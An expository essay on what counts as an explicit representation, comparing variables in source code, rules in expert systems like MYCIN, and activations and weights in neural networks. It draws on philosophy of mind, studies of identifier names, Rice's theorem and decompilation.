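# Explicit representations in program code and in neural networks

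## Programs, networks and what it is to represent something

A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. A number in a robot's memory can stand for the charge left in its battery, and a pattern of activity in a brain can stand for a face. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long argued over what makes a state a representation and what determines which thing it represents. The argument now matters in practice because engineers can inspect every number in a neural network, the technology behind current artificial intelligence, and still not know what, if anything, a given number stands for. In an ordinary program, they can often tell from the name of a variable.

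Roughly, a representation is explicit when it is held in an identifiable state that later steps of the system can use without much further processing. Researchers disagree about how to make this definition more precise and about how many of a trained network's representations would meet it.

### Source code and the running program

Source code is the text that programmers write and read. These lines might come from the software of a robot vacuum cleaner:

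```
battery_level = read_sensor()
if battery_level < 20:
    return_to_dock()
```

A processor cannot act on this text directly, so either a compiler translates it into machine instructions beforehand or an interpreter works through it while the program runs. As the program runs, or executes, it keeps values in memory, which together make up its run-time state. The location for `battery_level` may hold 64 at one moment and 19 an hour later, when the test on the second line succeeds and the robot drives back to its dock.

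The source code contains the 20, but not 64 or 19. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* calls this the dual nature of programs, because a program is both a text that someone can edit and a process. A question about what a program represents can be about the text or the process. The text shows what the memory location is for, but the location holds a charge level only while the program is running.

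### Weights, activations and training

A neural network also runs as a program, but programmers write only its general plan, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. The numbers that determine its behaviour come from training. The basic unit of the plan is a layer, which computes

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of input numbers and h is the list of outputs. W, a table of numbers, and b, another list, are part of the network's weights, which stay fixed while the network is in use. Each row of W produces one output. The network multiplies each input by the matching entry in the row, adds up the products, and adds the matching entry of b. ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces any negative result with zero. The numbers in h are activations, which the network computes anew for each input.

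Suppose the robot also has a tiny network that estimates how many hours the battery will last from two sensor readings. The readings are x = (2, 1), the rows of W are (1, −1) and (−2, 1), and b = (0, 1). The first row gives 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. The second gives −4 + 1 + 1 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so h = (1, 0). A final layer without ReLU computes 3h₁ + 5h₂ − 1 = 2, an estimate of two hours. This run from input to output is called the forward pass.

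Adding layers would be useless without ReLU or something similar between them. Two layers with no ReLU between them compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), a single layer with different numbers. The course notes *Neural Networks* explain that ReLU prevents this collapse by making the network apply different effective transformations in different regions of the input space. In the example, the second unit is off, but for readings that switch it on, the same weights would amount to a different formula.

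Training sets the weights by gradient descent. Say the battery in fact lasted one hour. A loss function measures the error, here as the squared difference (2 − 1)² = 1. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss L would change with each weight, and the training program moves every weight a small step the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights and η for the step size. With η = 0.01, the first row of W moves from (1, −1) to (0.88, −1.06), the output weight 3 becomes 2.98, and two of the additive terms drop slightly. The second unit's weights stay put, since it contributed nothing. On the same readings the network now outputs about 0.89, much closer to the truth. Training repeats such steps over very many examples. A large language model has billions of weights, takes text as input, outputs probabilities for the next piece of text, and uses more elaborate layers that also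 carry information between positions in the text. The division into weights and activations is the same.

Nobody decided, at any step of this procedure, what h₁ = 1 should stand for. The update rule needs only the error.

### Vehicle and content

Discussions of representation distinguish between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as a memory location or a pattern of activations. The content is what the vehicle represents. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the difference with an adding machine. One mapping picks out certain physical states of the machine as numerals, and another assigns a number to each numeral. The machine adds if, for example, being in the states mapped to 2 and 3 causes it to enter the state mapped to 5. Only the vehicles take part in this causal process, so the machine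 would run the same way if nobody had assigned numbers to its states.

Anything with representational content can be wrong. If `battery_level` holds 64 while the battery is nearly flat, the program misrepresents the charge, even though the memory cell has no electronic fault. According to Martínez (2025) in *Mental Representation*, it is widely agreed that any theory of representation must allow for such error.

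Machine-learning research often blurs the distinction between a representation's content and its vehicle. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means a component of a network, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space (a particular weighted combination of many neurons), and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Distinguishing these meanings separates two research questions. One is which contents a language model represents, for instance whether it has information about causes in the world or only about which words go together. The other is which vehicles carry those contents, single neurons or directions across many. It is clearer to use "feature" for the property that the activations track and to call the direction its vehicle.

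The word "representation" has a loose use and a strict one. In much of machine learning, any pattern of activations counts as a representation of the input. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how several fields use the term and describes this as its most permissive level, at which any internal state that carries information about something represents it. A person's heart rate, for example, would represent their excitement. The loose use lets engineers compare and improve internal encodings without first settling a philosophical dispute. But it doesn't allow for misrepresentation, and it assigns too many contents to a single state. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one would represent an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a bit of texture, all at once.

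A representation, in the strict sense, has to stand for something. Chalmers (2025) uses the term this way in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, as do Williams and colleagues, who add that the state must have the function of encoding information and thereby driving appropriate behaviour. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to explain why correlation cannot be enough. Suppose a state normally occurs when a dog is in view, but a horse in bad light also triggers it. If the state stands for whatever it correlates with, it stands for "dog, or horse in bad light", and the horse case is not an error. Calling it an error requires some further fact about what the state is for.

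Theories differ over what that further fact is. Chalmers sorts the main candidates into information, which concerns what a state responds to, and use, which concerns the state's effects. A unit that fires when the input contains cats plausibly represents cats, and it is further evidence if amplifying the unit makes the system talk about cats or seek them out. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither information nor use is enough alone, since information fits perception better than abstract ideas such as democracy, while use often leaves several possible contents. Other theories appeal to a state's history. Those that accept only evolutionary history have trouble with language models, which did not evolve, though Landau and Keren note that Nicholas Shea's version also allows functions to arise through learning and design. Egan doubts that any such natural relation will settle what a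 state represents. Philosophers have argued for years over whether the state that triggers a frog's tongue represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing, and on her view the answer depends on what the scientist is trying to explain.

This disagreement limits what an experiment on a network can establish. A good experiment might show that a state varies with the presence of cats and drives cat-related output, without showing whether the state represents "cat" or "cat-shaped thing". The strict use of "represent" is still the better one for questions about a system's beliefs or goals. On the loose use, those questions are almost trivial, because any layer whose activations still depend on some fact about the input represents that fact.

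### Active and standing states

People believe many things that they are not thinking about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. His belief is occurrent, or active, when the thought comes to mind, and dispositional, or standing, the rest of the time. On a common view, a standing belief is a stored representation that becomes active when the person retrieves it for reasoning. A counterpart in conventional software is a mailing address that stays in a file on disk until a routine loads it into memory to print a label.

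Chalmers applies the distinction between active and standing states to neural networks, placing active states in the activations and standing states in the weights. Between requests, a language model may have no activations, so whatever enables it to later answer that Paris is the capital of France must be in the weights.

The match is only rough. During a long conversation, a language model typically keeps some of the numbers it computed for earlier text and may make little use of them until much later, so they work more like a standing record. Weights, in turn, may not work like storage. Some part of them may represent the fact about Paris, or the weights as a whole may only ensure that the right activations arise when the question is asked. In the second case, the model is disposed to answer correctly but stores nothing that corresponds to a sentence in a file. Finding out which is true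 requires studying actual networks.

### Where, what and for whom

For any supposed representation, we can ask where its value is held, what it stands for, and what uses it. These questions are easy to answer for `battery_level`. Its value is held at a named location in memory, it stands for the charge as a percentage, and the comparison on the second line uses it. For h₁ in the toy network, the arithmetic shows where the value is and which later step uses it, but not what it stands for. In a large network, it also becomes hard to find where a value is held and what uses it, because one property may be represented across many units and each unit may affect thousands of later ones.

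The rings in a tree stump track the tree's age and anyone can count them, but as Martínez remarks, nothing in the tree reads them. Some philosophers conclude that a representation needs a consumer, a mechanism that uses it. Daniel Dennett went further in 1978, writing that the content of a vehicle "is and must be a function of its function in the system" (quoted in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, 2025). If he was right, nobody can say what a state stands for without finding out what it does. Baker and colleagues are more permissive. They observe that a state might contain highly relevant information in an easily readable format and still go unused, and that people disagree about whether it then counts as a representation. A researcher who finds activations that track the battery's charge may therefore have found a state that the network uses, as a program uses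 the variable `battery_level`, or one that goes unused, as the rings do in the tree.

Both active and standing states can be explicit. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes, in a sense, that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. These beliefs probably don't each have their own entry in memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual reply, which is that the person believes explicitly that there are eight and believes the rest only implicitly, because they can derive it swiftly. In this sense, a standing belief can be explicit as long as a representation with that content is stored. But swiftness is a matter of degree, and so is "without much further work" in the provisional definition. Some researchers emphasize how easily a simple decoder can extract the information, while others emphasize whether a distinct state carries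 the content or whether the system uses it.

People who build and oversee AI systems would like to look up what a model believes and what its goals are, instead of inferring them from its behaviour. Chalmers proposes building systems that keep a running log of these attitudes. He stresses that a list of active concepts would not be enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Similarly, believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal.

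Lie detection raises the same difficulty. A lie, on the usual definition, is a statement that the speaker does not believe, so detecting one from a model's internals means comparing its output with its beliefs. Williams and colleagues recount that early studies trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and that one study described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state carrying information about truth is a belief only if the model also uses it in a way that fits its content. A lie detector that read an unused state could score well in the laboratory and then fail on a model whose answers depended on something else.

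## How a representation is read from source code

Someone reading source code can usually tell whether the program uses a variable, because the text shows every line that mentions it. The text usually also shows where the variable's value comes from. The reader can largely work out from these lines what the variable stands for, even if its name is uninformative.

### A delivery robot and its battery

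The following program, in the style of the language Python, steers a delivery robot. The robot runs it ten times a second.

```
1  CHARGER: Place = Place(x=0.0, y=0.0)
2  def control_step(next_stop: Place):
3      volts: float = read_voltage(pin=7)
4      battery_level: float = (volts - 21.0) / 8.4
5      goal: Place = next_stop
6      if battery_level < 0.2:
7          goal = CHARGER
8      show_on_panel(battery_level)
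9      drive_towards(goal)
```

Line 1 stores the coordinates of the charging station. Line 2 begins a function (a named block of code that other parts of the program can run) that takes the next stop on the delivery round as input. Line 3 reads a voltage from a sensor. Line 4 rescales the voltage to a level between 0 at 21.0 volts and 1 at 29.4 volts, roughly the empty and full voltages of a pack of seven lithium-ion cells. The goal is the next stop unless the level is below 0.2, when it is the charging station.

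Line 4 declares `battery_level`, and the value is stored in the memory location with that name from then until the function ends. The declaration also gives a type, `float`, meaning a number that can have a fractional part. The type narrows down what the variable could represent. A `float` could be a charge, a speed or a price, but not a place on the map, and a type checker would flag `goal = battery_level` as a mistake.

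A reader can trace def-use chains to find out what uses a value. A definition is a line that gives a variable a value, and a use is a line that reads the value. A chain links a definition to the uses its value can reach before another definition overwrites that value.

| Variable | Definition | Uses it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| `volts` | line 3 | line 4 |
| `battery_level` | line 4 | lines 6 and 8 |
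| `goal` | line 5 | line 9, if the test on line 6 fails |
| `goal` | line 7 | line 9 |

The most important effect of `battery_level` is through the test on line 6, which determines whether line 7 runs and therefore which of the two definitions of `goal` reaches the motors. Programmers call this control dependence. A reader has to trace it along with the chains, which don't show it because line 7 does not mention the level and no line copies the level into the goal.

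We can tell from the same lines that `battery_level` stands for the charge in the battery as a fraction of a full charge. The value comes from the battery's voltage, rises from 0 to 1 as the battery charges, and sends the robot to recharge when it is low. The variable's name is consistent with this reading.

An engineer can test this reading with a debugger, a tool that can change values in a running program's memory. Suppose the sensor gives 24.36 volts, so `battery_level` is 0.4 and the robot is on its way to a customer. The engineer pauses the program just after line 4 and overwrites 0.4 with 0.15. This is an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal state to see what changes downstream. The reader can predict that the panel will show 0.15 and the robot will turn towards the charger, while `volts` stays at 24.36. A tenth of a second later, the function will read the sensor again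 and the robot will turn back to the customer. Overwriting the value with 0.3, or with 0.15 after line 6 has run, would change only the panel. If any of these predictions turned out false, the reader would have misunderstood the program.

### The same program without the name

Now replace `battery_level` with a meaningless name wherever it occurs:

```
4      g0034: float = (volts - 21.0) / 8.4
6      if g0034 < 0.2:
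8      show_on_panel(g0034)
```

The robot behaves exactly as before, because Python uses the name only to tell which occurrences refer to the same variable, and `g0034` does that just as well. The words "battery" and "level" helped only the reader. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, where they change the names in a program while keeping its operations and data flow fixed. They set aside some exceptions, such as programs that look up a variable by its name while running, where a new name could change what happens.

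A reader can still work out what `g0034` stands for. Line 4 ties it to a voltage between 21.0 and 29.4, a range that anyone familiar with batteries may recognize, and in line 6 a low value triggers a trip to the charger. These are the two kinds of evidence Chalmers distinguishes, what a state responds to and what it causes.

Renaming the variable `g0034` can still remove evidence of what it represents. When the robot climbs a hill, its motors draw more current and the battery's voltage sags. Suppose the battery is 30 per cent full but the reading drops to 22.26 volts, so `g0034` is 0.15 and the robot heads for the charger. The program has misrepresented the charge if `g0034` stands for charge, but it has made no error if `g0034` stands for voltage on a new scale. The nine lines are compatible with both readings, since a low charge and a low voltage are each a sensible reason to stop delivering.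 The old name favoured charge, because it recorded what the programmer meant the variable to track. On a theory that lets a designer's purpose determine content, the name is good evidence of what the state represents, even though it doesn't affect how the program runs.

The example also keeps its other names, and `read_voltage` and `CHARGER` carry much of the meaning. If someone replaced them too, the reader would have a function `f2` that takes the number 7 and a location at (0, 0), and would need to find the definition of `f2`, look up what is wired to pin 7, and perhaps go and see what is at those coordinates. Shen and colleagues leave such outside names unchanged in their standard tests because a short piece of code does not establish what they refer to. Reading a variable's content eventually depends on facts about the robot and its surroundings that are not in the code.

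Software can also do some of this work. Compiled programs usually no longer contain their variable names, and *DIRE* (2019) describes a neural network that guesses these names in code reconstructed from such programs. Its guesses exactly matched the original names up to 74.3% of the time. Programmers tend to give similar names to variables they use in similar ways, so a variable's use is a strong clue to its name.

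### Names that flatter a program

The meaningless name comes from *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a 1976 article in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers liked to label parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a researcher who does this is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and is likely to mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised researchers to call the main loop "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

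`battery_level` passes this test fairly well, because the sensor reading and the rule about the charger remain when the name goes. But suppose a programmer added this line to the robot's code:

```
robot_is_worried: bool = battery_level < 0.2
```

Under the name `g0035`, this is a value that is true when the charge is low and false otherwise. Nothing else in the program supports reading it as "worried". Someone might argue that the state has something in common with worry because it registers a threat to the robot and changes its goal, but that argument would have to rest on what the state does, not on its name.

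Melanie Mitchell, who revived McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics" in 2021, applied it beyond variable names to the everyday use of words like "understand" for what AI systems do, which can make their abilities seem more general than they are. Phil Agre, writing in the 1990s, thought the problem was more than careless labelling, because the practical aim of AI research was to build systems whose workings people could narrate in the vocabulary of reasoning and planning. He thought the vagueness of that vocabulary made methods seem more widely applicable than they were, but he did not regard this as conscious deception.

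Descriptive names are still useful despite the warning. A programmer who called every variable `g0034` would avoid names that flatter the program, but would also make it much harder to maintain. Researchers have measured how much harder it becomes.

### How much names help human readers

Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues, in *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, showed 128 programmers up to twelve short functions without comments. Each function had three versions, with names made of full words, abbreviations or single letters. After reading a function, participants described its purpose from memory, and two raters scored the descriptions from 0 to 5. The average was 3.91 for full words, 3.72 for abbreviations and 3.10 for single letters. The difference between full words and abbreviations was not significant, and only three of the twelve functions showed a significant effect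 when analyzed separately. Participants recognized quicksort, a standard sorting method, from the structure of the code alone. One of the three functions with a significant effect finds prime numbers, and its full-word version contained a variable called `isPrimeNumber`. A participant could write most of a good description by remembering that name, so the scores partly measure how much of the description the names already contained.

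Bugs are harder to find from names alone, but names that are words still help. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt asked 72 professional C# developers to find defects in small functions. One function was meant to join two lists but wrote the items of the second list to the wrong positions. Developers found 19% more defects per minute when the names were words than when they were letters or abbreviations. The standardized effect was 0.32, which is small to medium and means that the average difference was about a third of the standard deviation between developers. The type of name made no significant difference to finding syntax errors such as a missing semicolon, which a reader can spot without understanding the code.

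Two features of this experiment probably made the effect smaller. Comments above each function explained every variable, so developers could look up what single-letter names meant. The analysis also excluded anyone who failed to find a defect after three attempts, so the 19% is a difference in speed among people who succeeded. It doesn't measure how many more would fail on code with poor names and no comments.

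In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, Schankin, Berger and Holt found a similar advantage of about 14% in speed among Java developers, but it was clear only for the more experienced ones. Lawrie's team, by contrast, had found that single letters did more harm to people less at ease with the programming languages. The tasks were different, and novices may need names to guess what a function is for, while experts may be better at using them to notice that a line does the wrong thing. Neither study tested that explanation.

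The most recent experiment found less consistent results. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) had 50 computer science undergraduates predict the output of short functions, which requires working through the code. With the original variable names, 40.5% of answers were correct. Accuracy was 1.8 percentage points lower with uninformative names and 2.4 points lower with misleading ones, and answers to altered code took about a minute longer on average. With little more than a hundred answers in each condition, chance could easily produce accuracy differences that small. When uninformative names replaced the original ones, accuracy fell from 43% to 21% in JavaScript but rose from 38% to 53% in Python, the two languages tested. The researchers suggest that the original Python names encouraged hasty guesses, but say more testing is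 needed to know which of the differences are reliable.

In Nguyen and colleagues' study, correct answers took longer than incorrect ones when names were misleading, which was not the usual pattern in the other conditions. They infer that the successful readers stopped trusting the names and traced the flow of data and the uses of each variable, as in the robot example. They did not observe this directly, but it fits a small qualitative study, described in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021), in which six professional developers searched for faults more methodically when names were abbreviated.

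Misleading names are found even in ordinary software. For *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson gave nine professional developers six functions from real code libraries, either as written or with single letters for names. In three of the six, the original names gave no significant benefit because they were poor or even misleading. In the thesis behind the study, Avidan reports that misleading names were worse than meaningless ones and could lead to errors. Most participants also found the names of parameters, the values a function receives from outside, more helpful than the names of variables inside it. That makes sense if readers work out a variable's content by tracing where its value comes from. In the robot program, a reader can trace `battery_level` back to a sensor, but `next_stop` is passed in from elsewhere, so within the function the reader has little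 more than its name and type to go on.

Language models that read code are similarly vulnerable. Shen and colleagues found that misleading names often biased the answers of several older models, including GPT-4o-mini, towards the false meaning, although the effect was smaller when nearby code was enough to settle the question. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed scrambled programs.

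For people, then, good names mostly save time. They do not seem necessary in functions of ten or twenty lines, where a reader can trace every variable in a few minutes. None of these experiments used a program of a million lines, where nobody could trace everything and readers have to trust most names.

### Knowledge written down as rules

The robot's variable holds one number, but some programs store whole statements about the world. This was the central idea of symbolic AI, which *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) describes as building systems that reason explicitly by applying general rules to predefined symbols. Its best-known products were expert systems, programs meant to match a human specialist in a narrow field. Their programmers wrote the specialist's knowledge as rules of the form IF condition THEN action, and the system performed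 the action whenever something in its working memory matched the condition (Cummins, 1986, *Inexplicit Information*).

MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. A rule in its style looks like this:

```
IF    the organism's Gram stain is negative
AND   the organism is rod-shaped
AND   the organism grows without oxygen
THEN  conclude, with certainty 0.6, that it is Bacteroides
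```

The Gram stain is a dye test that divides bacteria into two groups. MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer, here the identity of the organism. It collected the rules that could conclude something about identity and checked their conditions. If it lacked a fact, it looked for another rule that could supply it, and if there was none, it asked the doctor. If the doctor is sure about the stain and the shape but gives the third finding a certainty of 0.8, MYCIN takes the lowest of the three values and multiplies it by the rule's certainty of 0.6, which gives 0.48 for *Bacteroides*. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with certainty 0.5, MYCIN adds half of the difference between 0.48 and 1, which raises the total to 0.74.

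All three questions about a representation are easy to answer for this rule. The rule is an entry in a file of rules, its wording gives its content, and the part of MYCIN that applies rules uses it whenever the identity of an organism is in doubt. Someone who deleted the entry could predict which patients' results might change. If the doctor wanted to know why MYCIN was asking about oxygen, the program could display the rule as the reason.

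Unlike `battery_level`, the rule also has internal structure. Its parts recur in other rules, and it matters which come after IF and which after THEN. Chalmers's worry about a bare list of active concepts does not apply to a stored sentence, because the sentence shows how its concepts fit together. This is why systems like MYCIN are the strongest classical case of explicit representation. The robot's rule about the charger is less clear-cut because it exists only as instructions the program carries out, and Cummins argues that executing a rule is different from representing it.

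Brian Cantwell Smith set out the assumption behind such systems in his doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), and called it the knowledge representation hypothesis. It holds that any intelligent process realized in a mechanism will contain structures that meet two conditions. First, outside observers naturally take the structures to represent, as propositions, the knowledge that the process exhibits. Second, however observers interpret them, the structures play "a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows this knowledge. "Formal" means that the process reacts only to the shape of the structures and has no access to their meaning. For example, if a system knows that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, it should contain a structure that we read as stating this fact, and that same structure should lead the system to give sensible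 answers about where dinosaurs could have lived.

Both conditions are necessary. A comment in the robot's code stating that batteries run down would meet the first but not the second, since deleting it would not change how the program runs. The activation h₁ in the previous section's toy network has a causal role, but nobody naturally reads it as a statement. A MYCIN rule meets both conditions. Renaming a variable affects only the first, because it removes much of what observers use to interpret the variable but does not change its causal role.

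Smith found it almost comical that programmers call the part of a system that processes these structures an interpreter. When an interpreter for the language LISP works out 2 + 3 and returns 5, he wrote, "the last thing it knows" is that the numeral 2 denotes the number two. Likewise, replacing "Bacteroides" with "G0041" in every MYCIN rule would not change the calculation. The robot can do without meaningful names because its sensor and motors link its variables to the world. MYCIN had no sensor, so its link to patients depended partly on words that doctors could understand. Doctors read its questions and typed in the answers, and a doctor who was told that the patient had G0041 would not know what to prescribe.

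In Smith's account, researchers arrived at this design after finding that general-purpose reasoning programs were too weak at particular tasks, and that programs made up of task-specific procedures were hard to extend to other tasks. They meant to combine the strengths of both by storing general descriptions of the world and using a separate procedure to reason over them. Smith judged the resulting expert systems relatively successful in some respects but inflexible in how they reasoned.

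Smith himself saw no reason to accept the hypothesis that knowing must work this way, and he was sceptical even of the weaker claim that something could be built that knows things by means of such structures. MYCIN does not settle the stronger claim, because its builders designed it to meet both conditions. A system not designed to meet them would be a better test.

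## What source code leaves unstated and what compiled code loses

The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program complain about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Doing so is usually poor play, because weaker pieces can attack the queen and force it to keep moving. Dennett found the remark useful for predicting the program's games, but he reported that nothing in the program, at any level, meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Someone could read every line of the full source code, with well-chosen names, and find no such rule.

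### Information that no state represents

Cummins used Dennett's story to ask how a system can have information that none of its states represents. He first set aside the easy explanation that the information is missing only from the source code. Suppose the program has a rule to bring out whichever piece currently has the highest rating, and its conditions usually hold early in the game, when that piece is the queen. The running system will then keep writing the goal "deploy the queen" into its memory, although the source code never mentions queens in this connection. Cummins regards this as an ordinary explicit representation because he is concerned with the representations a system constructs or holds while it runs. An engineer with a debugger could find this one.

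The harder case is a system that never constructs the goal. Cummins describes several ways it might still have the information, and he calls such information inexplicit.

Some information is implicit in the flow of control, the order in which a program carries out its instructions. Cummins imagines a program that looks for faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. The program can reach the capacitor check only if the power supply is fine, so it has that information without needing a variable called `power_ok`. Programmers constantly rely on this. A processor keeps the address of its current instruction in a register, and anyone who knows the program could infer the state of the power supply from that address. But the inference depends on how the program is arranged. If a programmer moved the capacitor check to the top, reaching it would no longer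 show anything about the power supply, even though the instruction had not changed.

Early queen moves in chess could arise in this way. Suppose a program considers its pieces from the lowest rated to the highest and stops at the first acceptable move. Its designer might expect this order to delay queen moves. But if the scoring routine rewards aggression, which suits the middle and end of a game, few opening moves by lesser pieces will score well enough, and the program will reach the queen much too early.

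Other information lies partly in the environment. Cummins's example is a set of directions to his house that uses only left and right turns, counts of intersections and a parked car as a landmark. The directions do not state where he lives. Someone who also had directions to Paul's house would have to follow both sets, in the streets or on a detailed map, to find out whether the two men live in the same place. Yet the directions can be wrong, since a guest who follows them correctly could end up at the bus depot. Similarly, the delivery robot's code did not state what pin 7 measured, which depended on the wiring.

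In the chess case, the opponents take the place of the streets. The program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents exploit this until only the queen can protect the program's knights. Cummins remarks that if anyone has the goal of getting the queen out early, it is the opponent. The flaw is still in the program, but someone who read the program without considering how good players respond would probably miss it.

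### Executing a rule and representing it

Suppose instead that the source code contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that even this program thinks it should deploy its queen. In his view, the program executes the rule but doesn't represent it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled but doesn't represent a rule about stretching. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because other instructions make it record them in memory and use them in its reasoning. But it cannot use the queen rule as a premise or weigh evidence against the rule, and Cummins thinks knowledge or belief requires both.

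Cummins argues that the chess system does not represent the rule, even though the rule is stored in a file on the computer's disk. The interpreter reads that file as a database, but the chess system does not read it. If engineers built the same chess player directly into hardware, there would be no file, and the play would stay the same. Whether a state is a representation can therefore depend on which system we ask about, even when one system runs on top of the other.

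Cummins rejects others' claim that the chess system has procedural knowledge, or know-how, simply because it executes the rule. He points out that nobody credits rubber bands with knowing how to stretch. He accepts the term when a system stores a rule about what to do as data. For example, a program that diagnoses broken appliances might store the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in", or the belief "if the appliance isn't plugged in, it won't start". With the belief, the program still has to work out that it should check the plug, so it will be slower and make different mistakes. Cummins concludes that the two versions know different things, rather than holding the same knowledge in two formats.

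Someone could reject his demanding conditions for belief and still distinguish executing from representing. MYCIN could look up one of its own rules and display it to a doctor, so the rule was data for MYCIN itself, whereas the queen instruction is data only for the interpreter. Both appear as text in the source code, so a reader has to find out what the running system can do with each.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

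Dennett's designer learned by watching games that the program tended to bring its queen out early. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, shows that no tool can report such tendencies from source code for every program.

Rice's theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what a program does with each input, including whether it runs forever. An example is whether a program ever outputs a queen move, as opposed to whether its text contains the word "queen". A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Under the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property.

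The proof builds on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide, for every program P and input x, whether P eventually stops when it runs on x. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for "sometimes outputs a queen move". For any P and x, they could write a new program:

```
run P on x and discard the result
output "queen to h5"
```

This program outputs a queen move if P stops on x and outputs nothing if P runs forever. The checker's result for this program would therefore show whether P stops on x. Turing showed that no algorithm can determine this in every case, so the checker cannot exist. The same argument applies to other non-trivial semantic properties.

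The result holds even for someone who has the complete source code, but it rules out only a single method that works for all programs. People often prove things about particular programs. Engineers also build useful checkers that err in only one direction. For example, a checker might flag every program that could misbehave, along with some that never would.

Rice's theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory. A chess program that must move within a minute on a real computer has a finite number of possible states, so exhaustive testing could in principle settle any question about its behaviour. In practice there are too many cases to test. If the program always answers the same position in the same way and its opponent has thirty legal moves each turn, ten turns allow about 590 trillion games. A single forward pass of a neural network always ends after a fixed number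 of steps, so the theorem doesn't apply to it and gives no reason to think that networks are harder to read than code.

Rice's theorem also has little bearing on representation. Two programs that produce the same outputs share all their semantic properties in Rice's sense, even if one stores a goal about the queen and the other does not. A similar argument shows that no general method can tell whether a given variable will ever hold a given value. But even a perfect predictor of behaviour would not determine what that value stands for.

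### What a compiler discards

Most people who use a program never receive its source code. They get the output of a compiler, often in "stripped" form, without the table of names that helps programmers find mistakes. Here is a small function in the language C, for a program that charges for parcels:

```
struct parcel { int weight; short zone; int price; };

int postage(struct parcel *item) {
    if (item->weight > 2000)
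        return item->price + 3 * item->zone;
    return item->price;
}
```

The first line defines a structure, a group of values that belong together. A decompiler, a tool that tries to turn machine code back into source code, might produce this from the stripped program:

```
int FUN_1139(int *p) {
    if (*p < 2001)
        return p[2];
    return p[2] + *(short *)(p + 1) * 3;
}
```

The names are gone, and nothing identifies the data as a parcel. The function now receives the address of some numbers. It compares the first with 2,001, and `p[2]` is the value eight bytes after the first. A reader can't tell from this code whether the function calculates postage or a tax.

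Much has survived, however. The constants and the comparison are exact. Each value still has its own place in memory, and a reader can search for the other instructions that use it. The processor has different instructions for two-byte and four-byte numbers, so the sizes are still visible. The program follows a calling convention, an agreement about where a function finds its inputs and leaves its result, which helps show where one function ends and another begins. Any text the program displays, such as an error message, must be in the file.

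Compilers also change code to make it faster. They may copy a short function into every place that uses it, write out a loop's steps one after another, or delete code that has no effect. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) explains that a decompiler generally cannot recover the original source code, because many different source programs can compile to the same machine code. Decompilers aim instead for a readable program that behaves the same way.

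### How much decompilers recover

A classical decompiler first lists the machine instructions and translates them into a simpler intermediate language. It then traces where each value goes and where each branch leads, much as a person follows def-use chains in source code. From these traces it reconstructs loops and conditions and infers types. Shimane and colleagues surveyed 405 studies and concluded that classical methods recover control flow and basic types reliably but recover names and higher-level structure poorly. Researchers have mostly used machine learning to recover names and make the output more readable.

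A tool can infer some of the missing names from calls to known library functions. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) gives the example of `strcpy`, a standard function that copies text. If a program passes two variables to it, the tool can label one as the source and the other as the destination. Such rules work poorly on code outside the patterns they were written for.

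In the largest recent comparison, *SoK*, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) compiled 500 C functions for nine kinds of processor, at five levels of optimization, with and without the table of names. They gave the resulting 45,000 samples to eight recovery methods based on language models. The best method, which repeatedly corrects its output using compiler errors and test results, produced code that passed the functional tests in 58% of cases. When the researchers recompiled its output, 22% matched the original machine code byte for byte. Success fell as optimization increased. Stripping the names mainly made the output less readable and had little effect on how often the best methods' code worked.

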